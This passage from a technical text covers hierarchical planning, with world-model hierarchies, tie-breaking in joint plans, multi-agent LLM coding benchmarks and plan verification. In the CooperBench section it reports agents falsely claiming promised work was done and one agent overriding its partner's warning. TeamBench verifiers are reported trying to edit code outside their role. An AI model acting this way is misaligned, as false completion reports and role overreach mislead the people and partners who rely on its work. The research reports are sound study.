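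Suppose the high level estimates a task return of 5 for a distant subgoal and 4 for a near one, while the low level's returns are −200 and −20. With λ = 0, the high level picks the distant subgoal. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 3 and 3.8, so it picks the near one. With λ = 1, the totals are −195 and −16, so it picks a subgoal of standing still, which scores 0 at both levels. Kreidieh and colleagues used values of λ between 0.005 and 0.02 in their experiments and found that larger values could slow or stop training.

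The added term raised the best return from 3.04 to 4.10 in a game where a four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs. It also raised the return from 3,852 to 4,546 in a traffic simulation, where automated cars learned to leave gaps that kept stop-and-go waves from spreading fully.

### A hierarchy that did worse than none

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, July 2026) shows that subgoals can be the main problem even when the low level doesn't change. Its experiment tested planning with a learned *world model*, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. The starting point was an existing system called LeWorldModel, which turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how primitive actions will change it. To plan, LeWorldModel searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final state is close to the latent state of a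 goal image. The search tries random sequences, keeps the best ones, tries variations on them and repeats. Because it has only one level, this is a *flat* planner.

Caselli and colleagues kept this system frozen and trained a high level on top. One network compresses a chunk of primitive actions into a *macro-action*, a list of 32 numbers. Another predicts the latent state at the end of the chunk. The high level searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal. The state predicted after the first macro-action becomes the flat planner's subgoal. Because the low level was frozen, the high level's experience could not go out of date.

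The main test was PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal image. The goal distance is the number of steps between the start and the goal in a recorded demonstration. The table shows success rates as percentages. The last two rows show results for the repairs described below.

| Planner | Distance 25 | Distance 50 | Distance 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
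| Naive hierarchy | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Restricted search, replanning as it goes | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| Restricted search, fixed list of subgoals | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

The naive hierarchy did worse than the flat planner at every distance, including the long ones where a hierarchy should help most.

To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the high level's subgoals with true future states from the demonstrations. Success at distance 50 rose from 38.7% to 73.3%, so the low level could follow good subgoals, but the high level was supplying bad ones. Even with the true future states, the low level failed in more than a quarter of attempts, so better subgoals alone would not have solved the task.

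### How the search exploits the model

The researchers then measured the error in the high level's predictions two macro-actions ahead by comparing them with the states in the demonstration. They used the demonstration's own macro-actions first, then those the search had chosen.

| Source of the macro-actions | Error after the first | Error after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.081 | 0.216 |
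| Search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The model predicted a much better ending for the macro-actions found by the search than for the real ones from a successful demonstration. The large error after the first macro-action doesn't by itself prove that the subgoal was bad, because the block could take another route. But when the researchers converted these subgoals back into images, the images were blurred and didn't match positions the agent could reach.

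A search that picks the candidate with the best predicted result out of many tends to pick one whose prediction is too favourable. Suppose 1,000 macro-actions would all leave the block at a distance of 1 from the goal, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best prediction will typically be about 0.03, even though the actual distance would still be 1. In the PushT experiment at distance 50, the high level tried 1,500 candidates in each of 40 rounds, so it had 60,000 chances to find a favourable error.

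The naive search could also choose any 32 numbers as a macro-action, but the model had learned only from macro-actions that came from real chunks of movement, so its predictions for unfamiliar numbers could be badly wrong. And because the search scored only the final state, it could choose a plan that passed through an impossible state.

### The repair and its limits

Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to real behaviour by building a bank of macro-actions from the training recordings and allowing only small changes to its entries. This raised success to 48.7% at distance 50 and 32.7% at distance 75.

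They also tried searching once at the start and giving the low level a fixed list of subgoals, with a set time for each. At distance 50, this reached 64.0% success with the restricted search but only 42.0% with the unrestricted search. At distance 75, the fixed list lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%, perhaps because the agent couldn't correct the list when a prediction was wrong.

The hierarchy beats the flat planner by 11.3 points at distance 50 and 14.7 at distance 75, but the comparison favours the hierarchy in two ways. At each distance, the researchers report the best of eight settings for the hierarchy and the best of three for the flat planner. The hierarchy also searched much more. At distance 50, its low level alone tried 27,000 candidates per plan, compared with 9,000 for the flat planner. Each planner's score at each distance comes from 150 attempts, so the 11.3-point gain is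 only about twice its standard error.

The restriction also made little difference in a second task, moving a cube. At distance 75, the naive hierarchy succeeded 66.7% of the time and the restricted one 69.3%, compared with 53.3% for the flat planner. Training the low-level model together with the high level, instead of freezing it, gave no measurable improvement.

### Two hierarchies that worked

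Caselli and colleagues adapted their design from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026), which also uses a long-range model to set subgoals for a short-range one but reports much larger gains. In that paper's tests, a real robot arm had to pick up an object and place it as shown in a single goal image. The hierarchical planner succeeded 70% of the time with a cup and 60% with a box, while a flat planner using the same low-level model never succeeded. The flat planner always tries to make the scene look more like the goal image, but the arm may first have to move away from its final position to fetch the object.

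On Push-T (also written PushT), the flat planner in that study succeeded 84%, 55% and 17% of the time at the three distances, and the hierarchical planner 89%, 78% and 61%. Model size doesn't explain these gains, because a flat model slightly larger than the whole hierarchy succeeded only 35% and 15% of the time at the two longer distances. In the hardest mazes, the hierarchy raised success from 44% to 83%.

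The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap:

- The April system keeps its search within the range of macro-actions seen in training. For each number in a macro-action, it cuts off values outside the middle 96% of recent examples.
- Its Push-T models have 94 million parameters in total, against 30.5 million in the July study.
- At the longer distances it plans four or five macro-actions ahead, whereas the July study tried one to three.

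Nobody has changed these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also found that macro-actions with too many numbers made the robot arm's subgoals harder to reach, and used four. But Caselli and colleagues saw no improvement on PushT when they cut theirs from 32 numbers to 8.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), published in October by several of the researchers behind the April system, gives each level its own latent state and trains all the levels together. In most of the experiments, each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. Training favours latent states that are easy to predict, so the higher levels tend to lose details that change too quickly. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail of its legs. The flat planner succeeded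 18% of the time in that maze, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four. Three levels that shared one latent state succeeded only a little over half as often as three levels with separate ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes by keeping the lowest-level planner and changing only how it measured distance to the goal. In the three-level model, this planner had a 22% success rate when it measured distance in the top level's latent space, so most of the gain also depended on planning through subgoals. The version with a shared latent state was trained the same way, so comparing against it doesn't show whether training the levels together helped.

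When the levels are trained together, a model could make perfect but useless predictions by turning every image into the same latent state, so the researchers added a term that keeps the latent states spread out. This wasn't enough on varied videos of real robots, where the model learned the background and lost track of the robot. They fixed this by also training the model to work out which action had led from one state to the next. On Push-T, the three-level model did poorly, probably because the recordings were short and provided only 58% as many training clips as the flat model had.

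A high level that discards whatever is hard to predict could cause trouble in a shared workshop. In one of the H-JEPA environments, a second dot moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place, and the higher levels did not retain its position. This did no harm because the dot was only a distraction, but the position of a colleague who moves unpredictably might be lost in the same way. A designer can check by training a small network to read the colleague's position from the high-level state, as Zhang et al. did for the dot.

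### Finding the faulty level

A low success rate doesn't show which level is at fault. To find out, the designer can replace one level at a time with a version known to work:

1. Measure the whole agent and a flat planner on the same tasks, with the same amount of search.
2. Keep the low level, but give it subgoals from a successful demonstration or made by hand. If success rises sharply, the learned high level was choosing bad subgoals.
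3. Put the learned high level back and have something reliable carry out its subgoals, such as a person operating the arm by remote control. If success rises sharply, the low level was at fault.
4. Replace both levels. If the agent still fails, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the timing of the subgoals or the test for success.

The fourth step matters because one fault can hide another. If the high level always chooses a cluttered bench and the gripper always drops the part, replacing either level alone leaves the success rate at zero.

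*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* applied the second step to the flat planner, which had never succeeded at picking and placing an object. Given a hand-made image of the grasp as an intermediate subgoal, it succeeded 80% of the time with both the cup and the box. Its world model was good enough, and it had lacked only the subgoal. The hierarchical planner also reached 80% with these images, so better subgoals could raise its success rate by 10 points with the cup and 20 with the box. Another robot controller, Octo, reached only 20% with the cup and 10% with the box when given the same images, which suggests that it was weak at carrying out subgoals. Low-level execution has also been the weak point in agents that operate websites.

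With learned options on a small grid, the designer can diagnose state by state which level is at fault. Liu and Jing worked out the best actions in every cell and sorted the failures into two kinds. If every option would take a wrong action, the low level needs repair. The fault is in the high level if at least one option would act correctly but the agent chooses one that wouldn't.

A handover can also fail because of the colleague. Subgoals taken from a recording worked with the colleague in that recording, but they may fail with someone who stands on the other side of the bench. The designer should therefore test first with a scripted partner who always takes the part the same way, then repeat the tests with real people. If success drops only with real people, retraining either level with the scripted partner is unlikely to help.

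## Carrying out a joint plan with several agents

A scripted partner always plays the same part in a plan. Coordination is harder when two agents each plan for the pair, because each controls only its own moves. In the group-utility planner, Blue works out what both players should do and then does its own share, which works only if Yellow has settled on the same plan.

### Two equally good plans

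Suppose two agents must swap places in a ring-shaped corridor. They succeed if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and otherwise block each other. A single controller would pick one direction for both, and so does the joint policy, which gives each matching pair of moves a probability of 0.5.

Each agent therefore derives a policy that picks clockwise with probability 0.5. These individual policies do not preserve the joint policy's link between the two choices, so the agents choose independently. All four combinations are equally likely, and the agents mismatch half the time.

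If each agent goes clockwise with probability p, they match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two agents each independently choose clockwise with probability 0.9, they choose the same direction with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. To match 99% of the time, each must choose the same favoured direction with probability of about 0.995. Larger teams need a stronger convention, since five agents who each choose clockwise with probability 0.9 all agree only 59% of the time.

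A mismatch isn't always serious, because the joint policy also covers the state after a collision and the agents can try again. If each agent's odds stay the same, they need 2 attempts on average at 50:50 and about 1.2 at 90:10. But if two robots are carrying a pane of glass, a mismatch may break it and rule out a second attempt.

### Breaking the tie

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give their agents two ways to break ties between plans. One is the weight w, which sets how much each player counts in the group utility and helps when the plans give the players different rewards. In the game where one player has to go around the other, a weight of 0.6 in Blue's favour selects the plan in which Blue waits, with a group utility of 8.2 against 7.8 for the other plan.

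That small gap does not reliably coordinate the agents. If we ignore discounting and treat each arrangement as a single choice, the planner's softmax formula makes the better arrangement about five times as likely as the other. Each agent then chooses it with probability 0.83, and their choices match 72% of the time. A weight of 0.75 widens the gap to 1 point and raises the match rate to 96%.

Both agents also need to use the same weight. If each uses 0.6 in its own favour, each expects the other to go around, and they match only 28% of the time, less often than if they tossed coins.

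The agents therefore learn w from experience. They start at 0.5 and, after each round, infer which weight best explains what both players did. Suppose Blue considers only two possible weights, 0.6 and 0.4, and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that Blue then waits while Yellow goes around. This outcome has a probability of 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 if the weight is 0.6, and 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.03 if it is 0.4. This one round raises Blue's confidence in 0.6 from 50% to 96%.

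In the ring-shaped corridor, both directions give both players the same reward, so changing the weight can't break the tie. The agents instead rely on a habit term. They count how often they have taken each pair of actions and add a bonus to the value of the most frequent pairs. Their first success is luck, but it makes them more likely to choose the same direction next time. A bonus of 1 point would again raise the chance of a match to 96%. Unlike w, the habit is specific to the grid where the agents formed it.

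### Settling on a target during the task

With both tie-breakers, agents learn between rounds, but a team with several stags to chase has to agree on one during the chase. In an approach called the Imagined We, simulated hunters picture the team as a single agent and reach this agreement by watching one another move.

Suppose Blue is heading for stag A when both partners turn towards stag B. If each turn is three times as likely when the team is hunting B as when it is hunting A, the two turns together favour B by nine to one, and Blue changes course. Each hunter's choice now depends on what the others have visibly done. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, simulated hunters converged on a common target even from a random start.

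A later study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, put simulated hunters in teams with people. Teams of people and Imagined We hunters caught about as much as all-human teams. Performance fell as the researchers replaced more people with hunters trained only to share the reward. In one recorded hunt, two people had agreed on a target, but a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different one. Eventually one of the people gave up on the agreed target, and all three ended up chasing different animals.

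This method requires that agents can see one another and that their movements reveal their aims early enough for the others to respond. A robot driving across a workshop, for example, could be going to any of several benches. In that case, it can help if the agents exchange information about their plans.

### Comparing plans before filling in the details

If two agents send each other every detail of their plans and each has 10 possible refinements, they have 100 combinations to check. In the late 1990s, Bradley Clement and Edmund Durfee developed a shorter description of an abstract plan, called *summary information*. It has a "must" list of what every refinement needs and a "may" list of what only some refinements need. A program builds these lists from the bottom up, and they cover conditions before, during and after the plan.

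Suppose the robot's plan is "deliver the part", which requires the trolley and may use either bench 1 or bench 2. The table compares this summary with three plans the robot's colleague might have.

| Colleague's plan | Result of the comparison | What the agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sort screws at the desk, using neither bench | No refinements clash | Start at once without discussing details |
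| Repair a lamp, which must have bench 1 | Some refinements clash | Rule out bench 1 for the robot |
| Repaint both benches | All refinements clash if the jobs overlap | Do one job after the other |

Like angelic semantics, the method analyzes an abstract action in terms of what its refinements could do, but it does so to determine whether two agents' refinements can coexist.

Agents can often resolve a clash at the abstract level by taking turns, but this may waste time. If the delivery takes 5 minutes and the lamp repair takes 30, taking turns requires 35 minutes. If the agents plan one level deeper, they find that bench 2 is free, so both jobs can finish within 30 minutes. They have to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra planning. They also can't detect a clash by comparing their plans if it involves something nobody listed, such as the floor space the trolley needs to turn.

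### Learning to coordinate over subtasks

Agents that learn from rewards can use the same idea. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) extends the pair's earlier work with Rajbala Makar. In its main example, two robots collect rubbish from two cans and take it to a dump. Each robot benefits from knowing which can the other is heading for, since going to the same one would waste a trip, but it has little use for knowing whether the other is following a wall or turning a corner.

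The designer therefore marks certain subtasks as *cooperative*, usually those at the top of the hierarchy. When a robot chooses within one of these, it takes into account what its partner is currently doing. Everywhere else, it acts as if it were alone. The value of fetching from can 1 while the partner fetches from can 2 is

Q(root, s, partner at can 2, fetch from can 1) = V(fetch from can 1, s) + C(root, s, partner at can 2, fetch from can 1).

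This is the MAXQ split, except that C, the reward for completing the rest of the job, also depends on the partner's subtask. V, the reward for fetching, is the same whatever the partner does, so the robot learns it once.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan keep the problem small by having each robot store only its own state and its partner's current subtask, which roughly indicates where the partner is. One robot alone has 1,116 states to consider, while a planner without levels that tracked both robots would have about 240,000.

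When one robot finishes its subtask before the others, the researchers let it pick a new one while the others carry on. They chose this over interrupting every robot to choose again, or making the first robot wait, because it requires no central controller.

In a larger test, four automated vehicles carried parts between a warehouse and four machines. Vehicles that learned selfishly improved slightly faster at first, but several would choose the same delivery and then have to wait. Vehicles that coordinated over deliveries ended with clearly higher throughput and beat three common industrial scheduling rules. Coordinating over navigation as well slowed learning considerably and did not improve the result. Traffic in this factory was one-way, so the vehicles gained little from coordinating their routes. On a two-way track, coordinating only at the top level, over deliveries, could leave two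 vehicles facing each other.

The method has other drawbacks. With eight delivery subtasks and four vehicles, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations to learn about in each state, and each extra vehicle multiplies this by eight. The vehicles must also share the same hierarchy, and the basic version assumes that messages are free, instant and reliable.

In a second version, the robot chooses whether to ask its partner before picking a subtask. It subtracts a penalty for sending the message from the value of deciding with the partner's answer, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of deciding without the answer. If the value is 9.5 with the answer and 8 without it, the robot should ask when the penalty is 1, which leaves 8.5, but not when it is 2, which leaves 7.5.

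### Coding agents in separate workspaces

These robots learned with partners that used the same list of subtasks. Agents built on language models can instead describe their plans in ordinary sentences. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough to carry out a joint plan.

In each of the 652 tasks, two agents must each add one feature to a real open-source code library. Each agent sees only its own feature and edits its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's copy. When both have finished, a small language model resolves trivial conflicts between their changes, such as differences in indentation, and a program merges the changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merge works and every test passes.

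The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so a compatible result always existed. But in 77.3% of tasks, the separate model solutions for the two features conflicted, so agents that ignored each other were likely to produce incompatible work.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of spoiling the result, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

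Talking reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. The useful messages named files and line numbers, which helped the agents avoid overlapping edits but didn't ensure that the two pieces of code would work together. In one case, the agents carefully divided the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use.

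Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- In 42%, the cause was *expectation*. An agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, it was *commitment*. For example, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, it was *communication*. One agent might ask which approach the other preferred and get no answer.

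With only 50 runs, the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the ranking of the causes is uncertain.

The commitment failures show a weakness in the rule that a partner must report when a goal is achieved or impossible. Levesque and colleagues' convoy drivers could rely on such reports, but here an agent sometimes falsely reported success, and its partner had no way to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes another exchange where one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a merge conflict. The other agent replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead.

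A single agent has an advantage in this comparison because it knows both features and works on one copy of the code. The lower score for pairs could therefore reflect the difficulty of divided work rather than poor coordination. A later version of the study, presented by Khatua and colleagues at the COLM conference in October 2026, addresses this by comparing agents with human developers. Under the same constraints, human pairs solved 9 in 10 tasks and agents solved 3 in 10. Even when each agent could solve its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair. The later version also lists trouble with version-control tools among the causes, so unfamiliar tools may explain some of the gap.

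### Half a map each

The coding tasks mix coordination with hard programming. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task to separate the two. Two agents were given the same 6-by-6 maze, but about half the cells were hidden from each, so they had the full map only if they combined what they saw. They had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both partial maps.

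Nearly all of the 32 models did worse at solving mazes when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The score is the fraction of the route a pair completes, so a pair that reaches the goal scores 1. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, while pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

Some failures were another form of the clockwise problem. One agent wrote positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. Either convention works if both agents use it. Neither agent noticed the mismatch because the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order. As a result, they combined their maps incorrectly.

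Strong agents tended to avoid this by defining their coordinates in the first message. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the performance of a pair of weaker agents, though the message couldn't have given them the route because o3 had seen only half the map. Designers may find it easier to fix the notation before work starts than to add a stronger agent later to clear up confusion.

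### Dividing the work by role

A designer can give agents different roles instead of similar jobs. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides software tasks among a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the code, and a verifier that approves the result. The computer's access controls enforce these roles, so no agent can do the whole job.

The roles helped less than their names suggest. Verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, or 22% if a missing verdict counts as a rejection. Much of the planners' information also seems to have been lost. Planners passed on 79% of the key terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' work. The 24% is a lower limit on how much information the executors used, since they could follow an instruction without repeating its words.

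On average, teams did no better than a single agent. They gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on the three fifths where it scored highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent does poorly. But chance may explain part of this pattern, because a single agent's low score is sometimes bad luck, and any second attempt would then tend to score higher. Sorting the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing teams with another set would remove this effect.

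It's also unclear whether the verifier helps. In tests with one model on 155 tasks, removing it raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs of six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the rate of complete passes by 11 to 12 points. The full team passed 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a fully informed single agent, but chance could explain the difference.

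Pass rates also may not show whether a team used its roles. Teams whose roles were assigned only by prompts passed about as often as teams whose roles were enforced, but their verifiers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often. A designer who wants an independent check needs to block the verifier from editing the code.

### Results with newer models

*CooperBench* and *The Collaboration Gap* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the best agents of late 2026. Newer results are better but uneven.

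In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26, and ordinary pairs did worse. Pairs using Relic, a system that turns lessons from past failures into rules for the team, succeeded on 28. Relic at least closed the gap between pairs and a single agent, though two extra successes are too few to show that the pairs were better.

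Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks from the full benchmark as broken, and Relic solved 371 of the remaining 469 (79.1%). If no agent could have solved the broken tasks, the original 25% would be about 35% of the remaining tasks. The broken tasks would have lowered the solo score too, so they don't explain why pairs did worse.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) tested coding agents with partners that others had built independently. The agents set records in the cooperative games Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, they generally did worse than specialised methods. Weaker models coordinated less well.

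Another November study, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), gave agents a shared place to leave notes without telling them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 trials and the much smaller GPT-5 nano in 45 of 49, but Google's Pro-tier model never did. The main difference was whether agents wrote any notes. Designers can't assume that a more capable model will share what it knows, so they should test for sharing or require it.

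### A team that formalised a large proof

Although pairs of agents struggled with two features, a much larger team of Claude agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Dozens of agents worked on different parts of the proof in parallel. They began in August 2026 and, according to Anthropic, worked largely on their own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform the agents used, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

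Machine checking could explain much of this success. The platform, Prove2Me, arranges the project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. If one agent needs a lemma that another hasn't proved yet, it can use the lemma's statement and continue, while the platform records the dependency. When the second agent finishes, Lean checks the proof, so the first agent doesn't have to read it.

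This addresses all three causes of failure in CooperBench. An agent can see which statements exist and who depends on them, so it doesn't have to guess what its partners are doing. It can't falsely report a proof as finished, because Lean would reject the proof. And a formal statement is much harder to misunderstand than a message about who will edit which lines.

However, CooperBench was machine-checkable too. Each agent could test its own copy of the code while it worked, but not the combined code, which a program merged and tested only after both agents had stopped. The proof project differed in that its agents could check each part against a shared statement before others built on it.

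Lean also can't check whether an intermediate statement is the one the plan needs. An agent can correctly prove a lemma that is too weak to use, or spend days on one that is false. The Claude agents therefore checked one another's statements. According to Anthropic, a separate program confirmed at the end that the final theorem matched the version in Lean's standard library.

The team had other advantages unrelated to checking. Human mathematicians had already supplied the abstract plan, and the milestones for Fermat's Last Theorem closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, so the agents could be fairly confident that the plan had a refinement. They also used a much newer model than those in the original CooperBench tests and generated about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each intermediate theorem.

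Large teams of agents have also succeeded outside mathematics. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler able to build the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. This shows that agents don't need formal proofs to work together on something large. But a compiler is unusually easy to test, since anyone can run it on existing programs and see whether they work.

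Neither project ran the same model on the same task without the shared checks, so their results don't show how much the checks contributed. Du and colleagues come closer with a controlled comparison. They gave teams of new agents rules learned on earlier projects, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. The teams' code scored 25.4% on tests of its behaviour without the rules and 34.6% with the rules as text. The score rose to 41.2% when software also applied the rules while the agents worked, by assigning reviewers and checking for evidence. Most of the gain came from providing the rules as text.

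## Checking that the actions achieved the plan

After a robot tries to hand over a part, its designer can check whether each step met its postcondition, whether the whole sequence of actions followed the plan, and whether the actions achieved the original goal.

Suppose the goal is for the colleague to have a bolt that fits a lamp. The plan is the handover method from earlier: go to the bench, hold out the bolt, wait for the colleague to grip it, and let go. The answers can differ in several ways.

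| What happened | Each step reached its postcondition | The actions followed the plan | The goal was achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handover went smoothly, but the bolt was the wrong size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both made every move in order, but the bolt slipped to the floor | No | Yes | No |
| The robot left the right bolt on the bench, and the colleague picked it up | No | No | Yes |
| The robot handed over the right bolt, but also put away a screwdriver the colleague was using | Yes | No | Yes |

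Each case needs a different response. If the bolt slipped, the robot can try again. If the bolt was the wrong size, handing it over again won't help, because the fault is in the plan. Leaving the bolt on the bench did no harm, but it would have if the plan had required a handover because the part was hot. Someone will notice the missing screwdriver only by comparing the actions with the plan.

Task-network planners mainly check whether the actions follow the plan. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains that their standard definition of a solution includes no goal state. A designer who cares about the result therefore has to add a test for it.

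*ChatHTN* (2025) checks this with *verifier tasks*. Its planner can ask ChatGPT how to break down a task, and it inserts a verifier task after every breakdown. The verifier task changes nothing, but its preconditions are the effects that the larger task should have had. If "the colleague has the bolt" isn't true at that point, planning stops. The planner adds these tests even after methods written by people, because in earlier work learned methods had interacted in unexpected ways and produced plans that didn't accomplish the task. Bercher, Höller and colleagues, in *More than a Name?*, examine more general rules for ensuring that a method's steps achieve the stated effects of its task. All of these checks use predicted effects, so the robot still has to check that the colleague actually has the bolt.

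### Recovering the plan from the actions

In classical planning, a program can easily check a log of primitive actions. It steps through the log, confirms that each action's preconditions held, and compares the final state with the goal. With a task network, if the log contains only primitive actions, the program must also find a way to break down the original task into exactly those actions.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed breakdown, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The breakdown never has to be very long. For example, fewer than 200 rounds of replacement are enough for a log of 20 actions and a network with 9 kinds of compound task.

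Behnke and colleagues proved that finding it is hard by encoding a known hard problem as a task network. In one version of that problem, corridors connect junctions, and a camera at a junction watches every corridor that meets there. The problem is to decide whether a given number of cameras can watch all the corridors.

Take three junctions in a row, A–B–C, with two corridors and one camera. The log contains each junction's action once per corridor: A, A, B, B, C, C. The network contains these tasks, in any order:

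- For each corridor, a task that becomes the action of the junction at either end.
- For each of the two junctions without a camera, a task that becomes two copies of one junction's action.

If the no-camera tasks account for the As and the Cs, both corridor tasks must become B, which is possible because both corridors end at B. The log therefore fits the network, and the breakdown shows where to put the camera.

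Now add a corridor between A and C, so that the log contains three copies of each action. The no-camera tasks use up the actions of two junctions, so all three corridor tasks must become the action of the remaining junction. But no junction touches all three corridors, so the log doesn't fit the plan, and one camera isn't enough. Twenty cameras can be placed at 40 junctions in about 138 billion ways. Good programs can skip most of these placements, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

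These actions have no preconditions or effects, and the network is only two levels deep. The only difficulty is working out which action belongs to which task.

The difficulty of checking mostly disappears if every method puts its steps in a fixed order. Each compound task then accounts for an unbroken stretch of the log, and a log of 20 actions has only 210 such stretches. A program can start with the shortest and record which tasks could have produced each one, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the length of the log. If the steps of different tasks can interleave, a task could account for any of the 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets of those 20 actions.

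When several agents work at once, their actions are often interleaved. Suppose each agent follows its own fixed list of actions, and the log doesn't record who did what. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that deciding whether the log fits the lists is NP-complete even with two kinds of action, if the number of lists has no fixed limit. If the log records the agent for each action, a program can compare each agent's actions with its list.

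The designer can avoid most of the difficulty by having the agent tag every action with the step it belongs to. The program then only has to check that the methods allow the recorded breakdown and that the actions are in a permitted order. Behnke and colleagues show that if the agent records only which methods it used, matching them to the log can still be NP-complete, because two actions with the same name may belong to different steps.

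For logs without tags, some verifiers translate the question into a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Others turn it into a new planning problem or adapt parsing algorithms. Almost all of them first write out a separate version of every method for each combination of objects. In a workshop with 100 objects, a method that involves two of them can have 10,000 versions.

### Checking while the agent acts

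An agent can detect a failure such as a dropped bolt during the job, instead of finding it in the log afterward. It can check that each action is possible before taking it, and that each step's postcondition holds after the step. It can then continue, retry or replan.

The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) checks each move before making it. A person and the robot assemble a block structure together, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their side. A language model chooses a subgoal and then a move. An ordinary Python function checks that the piece is available, fits in the space and has something to rest on. If the move fails a check, the function returns the reason and the model tries again.

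This check rules out impossible moves but not bad ones. In a pilot with five people, everyone finished the structure with the language-model robot. Four of the five gave up in frustration on another robot, which was trained with reinforcement learning and also restricted to legal moves. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the pilot shows that a partner can make only legal moves and still be hard to work with.

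### A web agent that checks each subgoal

Checking afterwards is harder when no simple rule defines success. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao studied this problem with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. A language model wrote a list of subgoals and then carried them out with clicks, typing and searches. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the subgoal's postcondition held. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could replan once, either continuing from the last success or starting again.

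The researchers also gave the agent reference plans. Experts had marked milestones for each task, a model turned these into sentences, and the researchers corrected the sentences by hand. With these plans, the small model gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. The plans had about three subgoals each, so if all subgoals were equally hard and independent, the agent completed each one about 73% of the time.

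The two percentages are close, but they may not come from the same tasks. An agent can complete every subgoal and still miss the goal, or reach the goal without completing every subgoal. To see how well completing the subgoals predicts success, the designer needs to know how many runs passed both tests.

Good plans still led to failure in most cases, so much of the problem was in carrying them out. About 34% of all actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of attempts to go directly to an address led to a page that didn't exist. In 10.4% of failures, the agent repeated the same action more than three times. It also confused things that looked alike. For example, when it had to filter job listings for the "Safety department", it clicked a "Safety" button that led to the company's safety practices.

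When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. But a valid choice could still be arbitrary, because the list gave the model no way to signal that it was unsure.

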